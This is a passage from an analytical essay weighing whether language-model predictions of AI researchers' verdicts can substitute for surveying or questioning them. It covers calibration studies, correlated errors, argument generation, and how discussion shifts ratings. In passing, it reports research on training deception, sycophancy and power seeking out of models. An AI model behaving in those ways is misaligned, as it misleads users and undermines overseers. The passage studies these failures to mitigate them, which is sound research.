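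The match was worse when the panels had to extrapolate further. The median estimate of how many groups would carry out ransomware attacks with the most capable AI help was 30 for humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. In a third study, on melting ice sheets, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. The models missed that figure even though the study appeared in 2019 and its results may have been in their training data.

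The models' stated uncertainty was less reliable than their estimates. On the benchmarks, the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases. The problem was larger in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked eleven models about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help. Rescaling the intervals largely corrected this, but it required questions with known answers. For predicted verdicts, researchers would have to provide those answers.

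### Asking again with one thing changed

It is hard to tell how much a question's wording influences a person's answer, because someone who is asked again in different words remembers the first version. Researchers can give a model each version in a fresh conversation. Baig and colleagues made simple use of this by averaging over both orders of two proposals.

Lorenz and Fritz found a more serious wording problem when they repeated a study of ransomware by Steve Barrett and colleagues. The experts' worksheet listed an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The human experts started from $550,000. On each model, four of the five panellists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question was about victims who pay, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000.

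The models' written reasoning revealed the misreading, and a cheap rerun confirmed it. But the only sign that something needed explaining was that the models' answers differed from the human experts'. If nobody had asked the experts, eight of ten panellists agreeing on the wrong starting point would have looked like a consensus.

Users can also change the evidence they give a model. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between predicted and true success rates fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. Restoring the agents' names recovered most of the accuracy, while a description of the benchmark alone made little difference. A human expert couldn't take part in the same experiment twice, because people can't forget a name they have just read. In the sea-level study, adding observations made after 2018 lowered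 GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%.

The same method would work on an argument about alignment. A user could ask what researchers would say about a predictive system's goals, first with the premise that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers, and then without it. Repeating this for every premise would show which ones the predicted verdict depends on. The researchers' own verdicts might depend on different premises, but the result would suggest which premise to ask them about.

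### When a prediction can replace a survey

Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, argues that language models can fully replace expert surveys under certain conditions. He studies the mass layoffs of US federal employees in 2025, coordinated by the Department of Government Efficiency initiative. Wu wanted to know whether agencies with a liberal reputation were more likely to have layoffs. By then it was too late to ask experts how they had seen the agencies before the layoffs, because the layoffs could have changed their answers.

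He therefore used three models released before the layoffs began. For every pair among 123 agencies, he asked which one people perceived as more liberal. This gave 7,503 comparisons, which he ran three times on each model, or about 67,500 queries in total. A statistical model then turned the answers into a score for each agency. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with expert scores from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives, and they predicted which agencies had layoffs.

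Wu sets two conditions for this kind of substitution. First, a strong theory or real-world evidence must indicate that the thing being measured matters for the outcome. Second, the survey must be one that researchers can't run now but could have run before the event. He reasons that if the experts were never accessible, the training data probably contain too little about their views.

Most questions in alignment fail the second condition because the researchers are still available. A question could meet it when a decision can't wait for a survey, or when someone wants to know what the field thought of a safety technique before it failed in public. Wu also concedes that there may be nothing to check a new measure against. He had this problem with his second set of scores, which rate how much people see an agency as a producer of knowledge, because no earlier expert survey had measured that.

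Lorenz and Fritz would instead use predictions to fill in the many numbers that a quantitative risk model needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that missing numbers are the main obstacle. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts and notes that methods from nuclear engineering assume people can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI. Experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values in them. A model filled in with thousands of cheap estimates can still have the wrong structure. Jackson and colleagues also consider it difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from human experts, so a predictor that matches the experts may still produce poor inputs.

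### A thousand answers from one model

It is tempting to treat a thousand predicted verdicts as a very large survey. This would be justified only if the errors in the answers were independent. Suppose that each answer has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two answers have correlation ρ. The average of n answers then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of n<sub>eff</sub> independent answers would have an error variance of σ² / n<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

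n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 queries and ρ = 0.5, this is 1,000 / 500.5, or just under 2, so the answers carry about as much information as two independent ones.

| Number of queries | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

However many queries someone makes, n<sub>eff</sub> never exceeds 1/ρ. At 14 cents each, the first ten queries cost $1.40. If ρ = 0.5, they provide nine tenths of the information available, and the next 990 add less than a tenth for about $140.

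ρ can be understood as the share of the error variance that comes from mistakes common to all the answers, which repetition can't average out. A model that always overrates novel proposals has a shared error, while the effect of the order in which it sees two proposals varies between queries.

Giving copies of a model different roles doesn't seem to make them much more independent. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates from the same model in different roles differed by 2.4 percentage points, while those from different models in the same role differed by 4.8. After the panellists read a summary of the first round, the differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. Discussion can also lead the only panellist with the correct answer to abandon it. The only Opus 4.1 panellist to read the ransom question correctly first estimated $575,000, then learned that the panel's mean was $254,000 and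 lowered its estimate to $275,000 because the first one was an outlier.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Wu's results allow a rough estimate of how strongly such models' errors are correlated. The scores from Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4 had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, but only 0.80 and 0.82 with the experts' scores. The correlation that remains between the two models after removing what the experts' scores account for is

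(0.92 − 0.80 × 0.82) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.82²)) ≈ 0.77.

For the other two pairs of models, the correlation between errors is 0.57 and 0.61. At the average correlation of 0.65, the three models would count as about 1.3 independent ones. These correlations may overstate how much error the models share, because the expert survey dates from 2014 and some agencies' reputations may have changed since.

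Bowkis and colleagues explain that such correlations are likely because AI agents often share weights, architectures and training data. Agents trained against the same reward model, which scores their outputs during training, also inherit its biases.

Researchers also share biases, so a fair comparison must apply the formula to them too. If the correlation between their errors were 0.2, ten researchers would count as 3.6 independent ones, more than any number of queries to a model with ρ = 0.5. If it were also 0.5, they would count as only 1.8, the same as ten queries to that model. Asking people is worth more per answer only to the extent that they are more accurate or make different mistakes.

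Correlated errors do much less harm when a user compares two answers, because the shared error largely cancels. The error in their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which shrinks as the correlation ρ rises. At ρ = 0.9, it is a tenth of the variance for independent answers. One model is therefore better suited to testing how a premise changes an answer than to counting votes, provided its bias is about the same with and without the premise.

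## Does asking researchers produce arguments that a prediction would miss?

The first advantage claimed for asking researchers is that one may reply with an argument that changes how everyone else sees the question, while further queries to the same model mostly repeat its errors. This advantage depends on whether a model could have produced the argument itself. Models already produce many of the objections that researchers raise, but they are much less reliable at identifying which ones matter, unless the objections can be tested against a benchmark.

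### What a reply can contain

Researchers who answer in their own words usually give a reason with their verdict. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to review papers that AI agents had written on the researchers' own questions. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto rejected a paper in which the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would. Nguyen called this "a huge leap", and anyone can check his reason without trusting his judgement.

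In his reply, Nguyen also named two earlier groups whose research he thought already covered the agent's contribution. He and his co-authors had spent months on the same question and had unpublished findings that nobody outside the project had seen.

A reply can also contain a counterexample. According to one text in Cooper and colleagues' collection of rated arguments, approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, lets them express their preferences without strategy. A critic imagines Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. She would naturally express this by voting for both A and B. But if she is sure that C will lose and fears that B will beat A, she does better to vote only for A, so she has to think strategically.

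Sometimes the most useful reply explains why the respondent can't answer the question. CaML, which runs a monthly survey on AI alignment, posted polls on disputed questions to the Effective Altruism Forum and asked readers how likely they thought each claim was. Fifteen alignment researchers had already taken the survey. A reader called Vasco wrote that he didn't know how to answer because the questions needed much more precise definitions. He could see AGI (artificial general intelligence) as having already arrived or never arriving, depending on how it was defined. "Benchmarks will become useless" could refer to 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks, and to current or later ones. He said he could strongly disagree or strongly agree depending on such details, and suggested clarifying each question until the forecasting site Metaculus could publish it.

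One of the organisers accepted the concern but said that more detail might make the polls less accessible. Another participant reported changing an answer "quite a lot" after learning from a comment that they had misunderstood the question.

A predictor that can only return percentages would be wrong about Vasco whatever number it gave. But his complaint about ambiguous terms isn't hard to foresee, because CaML had invited readers to point out ambiguous questions. A model given the same request might well have picked out the same terms.

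### Predicting an argument means stating it

Vasco's complaint is an example of a more general problem for the claim that researchers bring new arguments. Suppose researcher R would raise argument A if asked.

1. To predict that R will raise A, a predictor has to state A.
2. Once the predictor has stated A, the user has the argument without asking R.
3. Asking R therefore adds an argument only if the predictor would not have stated it, either because the argument is beyond the model's abilities or because it depends on information that the model lacks.

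Suppose R would object to Bengio's proposal that a hidden goal would make a system's errors occur together. A predictor that forecasts this objection has to write it down, so the user can examine it without asking R. Asking R would confirm that R holds this view, but it wouldn't change how good the objection is.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument against theories that claim to predict the course of history in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. History depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and people can't anticipate today what they will only know tomorrow, so they can't predict history to the extent that new knowledge influences it. Popper still allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist testing a theory by predicting what will happen under given conditions.

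Popper found the point about knowledge convincing but conceded that it wasn't a logical proof. Elsewhere he offered a proof of a narrower claim, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He extended this to societies of predictors that forecast one another, which can't predict their own future knowledge either. But the proof doesn't rule out one predictor forecasting another's results, even if the other is human. A model that knows more than R or reasons faster could write down R's next argument before R thinks of it.

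*Popper and the Course of History*, a Mises Wire article from an institute devoted to Austrian economics, objects that Popper's premise is true by definition. It compares the premise to a professor's claim that students won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, asking researchers by definition adds any arguments that a predictor would miss, but there could be many such arguments or none. The article accepts that past surprises make future ones likely, but denies that logic can establish this, so we need evidence to estimate how many arguments a prediction would miss.

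Predictions can also be vague. The same article mentions that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build it. A model could likewise predict that R will attack one of a theorem's assumptions without predicting which one or why. R would still have to supply the argument, although the prediction would suggest what to ask about.

There is also a practical gap between being able to state an argument and making it available. Suppose a model writes A in 1% of its attempts when someone asks it for an objection. With 300 attempts, the probability that A appears at least once is

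1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95.

The user then has to find A among 300 objections. This would take 25 to 75 hours at 5 to 15 minutes per objection, the pace at which Cooper and colleagues rated short texts. The model could also have written A, but R might name it within minutes and save the user most of the search.

### A correct verdict without an argument

Popper's reasoning doesn't apply to a system that predicts only verdicts. It might learn that R has rejected every plan that relies on a single safety filter, and correctly predict that R will reject the next one, without identifying what is wrong with the plan. In the proposal test by Baig and colleagues, some models similarly relied on which techniques a researcher usually liked. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a predictor would supply the researcher's arguments.

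Good reasons don't guarantee a correct verdict either. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared how models and humans judged the novelty of research ideas. The models rarely made things up, and the material they were given supported most of their reasons. But their novelty scores matched the human scores less closely than the quality of these reasons would suggest, partly because the models avoided both ends of the scale. So anyone testing whether a model's answer can replace a researcher's reply has to test its arguments and its verdicts separately.

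### When a benchmark can choose among ideas

Models do best when an automatic test can show which of their ideas work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied ten common failures of language models, such as deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's beliefs) and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of the literature and proposed ways to train the failure out of a small model. For each method, they trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five public benchmarks, and posted the results for the other agents to build on. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

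The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average search of 6.4 hours. On three of these, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

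Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents could revise theirs many times. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it is partly luck. The researchers may not have been the strongest in the field, and those at leading AI companies might have had more time and resources.

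A rough calculation shows how much the number of attempts matters. There were about four human ideas per failure. Suppose that the agents' ideas were no better on average than the researchers', and that all the scores were independent draws from the same distribution. The best of the 154 ideas would then come from an agent with probability 150/154, or 97%. The agents would win all seven comparisons with probability

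(150/154)<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.83.

The agents' ideas weren't independent, since they built on one another. Still, winning all seven is roughly the expected result if a typical agent idea were no better than a typical human one. The agents' success shows that many scored attempts beat a few unscored ones, which is enough if the goal is to find a method that works.

Another experiment by the team comes closer to testing what asking adds. They started 30 new runs from one human idea each, which the agents had to implement faithfully before they could change or abandon it. They compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets performed about equally well, so a researcher's suggestion made no noticeable difference to what the agents eventually found.

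The agents did stay close to the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But a model that scored novelty didn't rate the human ideas as more original. It gave the agents' winning methods 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas 36 and 41. When the team accepted only methods that scored high enough on novelty, the winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

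So humans are no longer the only source of new ideas for failures that benchmarks can measure. Benchmark scores identify the good idea among 150 attempts, as R did in the example of the 300 objections.

### When researchers have to judge the result

Agents did much worse when they had no benchmark to check whether they had answered the question. Kirgis and colleagues chose two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from the data it was built for. An agent running Opus 4.8 got each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for model calls, and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the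 other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents failed even though their hypotheses, as both reviewers noted, resembled the reviewers' own first approaches to the problem. The agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Each agent could also get good criticism by sending its paper to a copy of the model that acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished document. The table compares some of the human reviewers' main criticisms with comments from the agents' final self-reviews.

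| Paper | Human reviewer | Agent's self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list might measure topic instead of wordiness |
| Data shifts | A few failed signals don't show that none would work | Six hand-designed statistics can't rule out an advantage |
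| Data shifts | Two earlier groups had already covered the contribution | The result largely confirms what people already expected |

Most of the human reviewers' objections closely match ones in the models' reviews, and only the reference to specific earlier work is clearly more informative than the model's version. The human reviewers contributed mainly by identifying which objections were fatal. The models' reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again with better data.

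The self-reviews never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewing model recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. The human reviews are also limited, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are a very small sample, although repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the same failures.

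Because the papers were unpublished, the researchers also knew findings that the agents couldn't look up. Better reasoning can't remove this advantage. A stronger agent might have run similar experiments and reached the same result, but it couldn't have known that the researchers already had it. Publication removes much of the advantage. The personas paper is now public, so any model with web access can read its findings. Failed experiments that nobody writes up may stay private for much longer, and asking is often the only way to learn about them.

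### Arguments on conceptual questions

Both projects were about empirical research, where experiments at least provide some feedback. The evidence on conceptual arguments is weaker. In the 2025 version of LMCA, Cooper and colleagues' collection, 478 of the 951 rated arguments came from models, and these were disproportionately weak.

This doesn't show how well models argue in general, because the team's selection process favoured arguments that are hard to judge, including bad ones that sound good. The team had models write a large number of critiques and had its best model judges rate them. It then mostly kept critiques on which the judges disagreed, plus some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. The models used were also from 2025 or earlier.

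By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had a way to score newly written arguments. If a text already has three rated arguments against it, one model writes a fourth, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the first three arguments with their ratings. The team reports that these ratings are fairly accurate, but it hasn't yet added this test to its Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rubric also doesn't measure originality. A model could score well by finding the standard objection to every text, which is useful, though researchers would be least needed for it.

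*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tested models on seven tasks involving scientific arguments, including writing rebuttals. Even the leading models of the time struggled. But when the researchers trained small models to work through an argument in steps, those models approached or beat much larger commercial ones. At least some of the weakness was therefore due to how companies had trained their models.

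*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of how language models affect research, mentions studies in which GPT-3 produced texts comparable to those of professional philosophers, including Daniel Dennett. A text can sound like Dennett and contain only arguments he had already published, so these studies don't establish that GPT-3, which dates from 2020, had mastered philosophical argument. A text that repeated his published arguments would be a good prediction of Dennett, but asking him might still have produced something new.

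The claim that only humans bring new arguments to conceptual questions is therefore still unproven, and the evidence against it is mostly indirect. A direct test would collect a model's objections to a position before asking any researchers. Judges who didn't know the source of each objection would then rate them all, and the researchers' contribution would be the good objections missing from the model's list. Judging by the reviews of the two NeurIPS projects, there would be few of these. The researchers would be more useful for saying which of the model's objections to take seriously.

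## What happens to a researcher's judgement under questioning?

When questioned, a researcher may change their judgement about which objections are serious. Defenders of consultation see this as an advantage, because they expect the later judgement to be better founded and harder to predict. The evidence partly supports them. Researchers correct misreadings and sometimes back away from confident judgements, but disagreements about what future AI will be like mostly persist after discussion.

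### What discussion did to the proposal ratings

In the proposal test by Baig and colleagues, the four researchers on each question discussed its three proposals in pairs for about 12 minutes before revising their scores. The two pairs didn't discuss the question with each other. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This is a stricter test than checking whether partners agreed, since partners can agree because one of them gave in.

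The table shows how often the preferences matched, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

The team highlights a rise in agreement from 53% for all ratings before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence ratings after it. But keeping only the strong-confidence ratings raised agreement to 59% even before discussion, and agreement across all ratings fell to 49% after discussion. Only the rise from 59% to 68% among strong-confidence ratings suggests that discussion helped, and the samples are small. Even if all the comparisons were independent, that 9-point difference would have a standard error of about 8 points.

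Before discussion, about 45 of the 76 strong-confidence preferences matched the other pair's and 31 didn't. Afterwards, about 44 matched and 21 didn't, so the number of matches hardly changed while the number of mismatches fell by about a third. Some researchers may have switched to the other proposal, but the totals would look the same if nobody had switched and some had only become less sure of preferences the other pair didn't share.

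In one discussion that Baig and colleagues summarise, a researcher strongly preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, leave detectable traces. She thought it was the simplest first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal. They agreed to disagree, and neither reversed their ranking, but the first researcher ended up giving both proposals a 3.

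If the researchers' errors were mostly random, averaging two people's scores should help about as much as letting them talk. An appendix tests this on strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least one point. Agreement was 59% before discussion, 57% when the team averaged each researcher's score with the partner's, and 68% after discussion. The team concludes that discussion adds something the separate scores don't contain. That is plausible, but the averaged scores left only 44 preferences to compare, and the 11-point advantage of discussion over averaging has a standard error of about 10.

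The results for individual researchers are more consistent. Seven of the ten gave strong-confidence preferences after discussion, and all seven matched outsiders more often on these than on everything they had rated alone. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 preferences, and their match rate rose by only 2 percentage points. The other six supplied the remaining 28, and their combined rate rose from about 52% to 75%. This comparison again doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of counting only strong-confidence preferences.

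### Which disagreements a question can settle

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why researchers had disagreed. Fable 5 summarised 129 disagreements and assigned each a main cause from a list it had helped to draw up, so the share attributed to each cause is approximate.

| Main cause | Share | What questioning can do |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Send them back to the passage |
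| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Help only if somebody can explain the text |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Settle what counts as an answer |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Name the work |
| They had different empirical expectations | 23% | Bring the expectations into the open |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Bring the weights into the open |
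| Other reasons | 19% | Unclear |

A short conversation can usually resolve a misreading, an unclear instruction or an unfamiliar paper, which together account for 31% of the disagreements. Confusing text is harder to resolve because a language model wrote these proposals and took no part in the discussion, so two confused readers could only guess at the meaning. If a human author took part, those cases might be easy too.

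Another 44% came from different expectations or different weights. If one researcher expects a monitoring technique to work on more capable models and another doesn't, both can give reasons when asked, but neither can run the experiment during the conversation. Baig and colleagues recommend keeping future raters to their narrower areas of expertise to reduce disagreements of this kind. That might raise agreement by selecting people who share expectations, whether or not those expectations are right.

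This division counts against the claim that questioning gives researchers an advantage over a predictor. Questioning works best on misreadings and gaps in knowledge, and a model that reads carefully and knows the literature may have neither problem. Differences in expectations are harder for a predictor to handle, but they are also harder for an interviewer, who may get a good explanation from the researcher but no change in verdict.

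### How far rereading gets without any questions

Cooper and colleagues also had raters discuss large disagreements in LMCA, their collection of rated arguments. A rater who overlooked something, such as another possible reading of the text, may add a new score with a comment explaining the change.

To see how much such discussions change scores, the team randomly chose 52 arguments against 19 texts. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some. They first worked without seeing each other's scores, then spent 7 to 8 hours in two meetings and more time writing, discussing and revising. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

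The table shows how far various ratings were from the group's final average. The distance combines the gaps on the separate rating scales, and 0 means identical ratings.

| Ratings | Distance from final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081–0.127 |
| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058–0.069 |
| Emery Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper's ratings after she rechecked them | 0.077 |
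| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

A working day of discussion brought the raters closer together. But Cooper had rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and that alone reduced her distance from 0.123 to 0.077. Since her final distance must lie between 0.058 and 0.069, rechecking accounts for 71% to 85% of her total improvement. She had the best model judges' scores available while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with looking again.

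Cooper isn't a typical case, because she had made many of her first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric, so rechecking also brought them up to date. The margins of error are also wide. Even so, her case is a reason not to attribute every change between a first verdict and a later one to questioning. Someone who wants better verdicts could start by asking researchers to read the item twice, which takes less time than a meeting.

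The meetings resolved the vast majority of the large disagreements, leaving no two raters more than 0.3 apart. Raters even came to agree on the strength of one argument while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. Some disagreements were trivial to fix. Raters often differed widely on how much of an argument was correct because someone had misjudged the proportion of correct claims by eye.

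Three disagreements stayed large. In one, each side still found the other's reading of the text implausible. The second was about how compelling an imagined example was, and the third was about whether the original text had already allowed for the objection. Raters had a similar difficulty with another text in the collection, which claims that choosing a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection to it relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it harms some particular person. Many people find this view appealing at first, but philosophers have developed well-known arguments against it. Raters had to decide whether to judge the objection by its initial appeal or in light of those arguments, and they didn't always weigh the two the same way.

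Small disagreements in the middle of the scale could be harder to explain than large ones. When two raters' scores fell between 0.2 and 0.8 and differed by less than 0.3, Cooper and colleagues sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference. A researcher asked to defend a 0.5 against a colleague's 0.6 may therefore make up a justification on the spot.

It is also less clear here than in the proposal test that discussion improved the verdicts. The team measured raters against an average that included everyone's final ratings, and most raters had taken part in the same discussions. A persuasive participant who was wrong would have moved the others' ratings and the average in the same direction.

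### When an argument meets a settled preference

Psychologists and economists have studied a simpler kind of questioning, in which people make choices that break a rule of rational choice and then hear the case for the rule. For example, many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million.

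This combination breaks the independence axiom, which the statistician Leonard Savage defended. Under the axiom, a part that two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. In each pair, both options include the same 89% chance of one outcome, which is $1 million in one pair and nothing in the other. Without that shared part, the two pairs are identical.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave people problems of this kind along with written arguments for and against the axiom, and let them reconsider. Violations persisted even after people had read a clear argument for it. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) got a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Participants first said, with money at stake, which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, and then chose between lotteries. When a choice conflicted with an axiom they had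 picked, they could change either one. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit.

The two experiments differ in several ways, so any explanation is tentative. One likely reason is that Slovic and Tversky presented an outsider's argument, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a conflict between two things they had said. An interviewer can do the same with a researcher. If the researcher has given "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, she will probably accept that one of the numbers has to change. A predictor could spot the inconsistency in her published work but would have to guess which number she would change.

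Disagreements between researchers about AI are rarely this clean. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people concerned about existential risk from AI and sceptics of it. The two groups exchanged arguments over eight weeks and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' about 0.1%.

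The two groups were much closer on whether AI would lead to a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. So part of the dispute was about timing and which outcomes counted. The rest resembled the differences in empirical expectations among the proposal raters. Eight weeks resolved no more of it than 12 minutes had resolved of the raters' differences.

People might keep their views under questioning because they are stubborn or because they have already heard the arguments. The second explanation is a reason to trust a predicted verdict. If a researcher has heard every standard objection to their published view, hearing those objections again will not change it, so a model can predict their verdict by giving the published view.

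### Five answers that Anthropic followed up

Anthropic has used its own staff's judgement to decide whether a model has passed a safety threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 defines the threshold as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them believed better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

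METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that five of the 16 had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely", the lowest option, which covered any probability below 50%. Anthropic then contacted these five. Anthropic said they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

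On the charitable reading, questioning helped by correcting a misunderstanding. Replacing a researcher is a much more demanding standard than doing most of a researcher's short tasks, and someone filling in a form could easily confuse the two. A brief conversation would clear this up, whereas an accurate prediction of the first answers would have repeated the mistake.

The employees may instead have noticed which answer their employer wanted. They could see from the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries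 of the exchanges. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a comment included in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first, and pointed to possible groupthink and professional pressure.

Following up only the five alarming answers would bias the result even without any pressure. Suppose three of the other 11 employees had also misunderstood the threshold and imagined a harder one than Anthropic meant. Nobody went back to them, so their errors would have stayed in the data while errors in the opposite direction were removed. Questioning everyone, or a random selection from both groups, would have avoided this.

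One of the five never directly answered the original question. METR first objected that this made the phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate, but dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. Fifteen people put the probability below 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but thought the survey was weak evidence for this.

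### An invented interview about goals

Suppose an interviewer asks a researcher how likely it is that a system trained only to predict will stay free of goals as it grows more capable, and she says 70%. The interviewer then asks what she would count as a goal. She hesitates because she has been thinking of two definitions. Under the narrow one, a system has a goal if it chooses its predictions for their effects on the world. Under the broad one, it also has a goal if somebody can build an agent around it that behaves as though it wanted something.

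With the terms separated, she puts the probability that the system stays free of goals at 85% in the narrow sense and 40% in the broad one. Her original answer fits a mixture in which the narrow sense had two thirds of the weight:

2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.70.

So far she hasn't changed her mind about anything. She has found out that she was answering two questions at once.

The interviewer then objects that a hidden goal would make a system's errors occur together. The researcher had assumed the errors were close to independent, so she lowers her estimate from 85% to 75%. Finally, the interviewer mentions that most of her colleagues said 60%. She lowers her estimate again, to 65%, but can't give a reason when asked.

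In the interview, the researcher split her estimate into two after hearing a definition, changed one of them after an objection, and changed it again after a mention of the colleagues. Only the objection gave her a better reason for her view. Under the rule that Cooper's raters followed, she should not have made the last change, from 75% to 65%. But a record of her first and last answers would show only that 70% became 65% and 40%. A model trained on many such records would learn to predict the effect of social pressure along with the effect of good objections.

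A predictor that returned 70% would have matched her first answer, but that figure would not help someone deciding whether to build an agent around the system, who needs the 40%. The user could ask the predictor about each sense separately if somebody notices that there are two, and a model can probably notice this as well as an interviewer can. But if the researcher has never written about the senses separately, only she can confirm the two numbers.

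### Predicting the verdict after reflection

Someone who prefers prediction can reply that a model could learn from verdicts that researchers gave after discussion, and then predict a researcher's reflective verdict directly rather than their first reaction.

The proposal test already works like this, since its labels come from revised scores, and the best model got 60% of them right. A reader of the forum version pointed out that the researchers had been able to discuss their judgements and the models hadn't. Baig and colleagues conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The reader also wondered whether the models mainly needed a debate with each other. The team expected a reasoning model to use its budget better by thinking alone than by acting out a discussion, but didn't compare the two.

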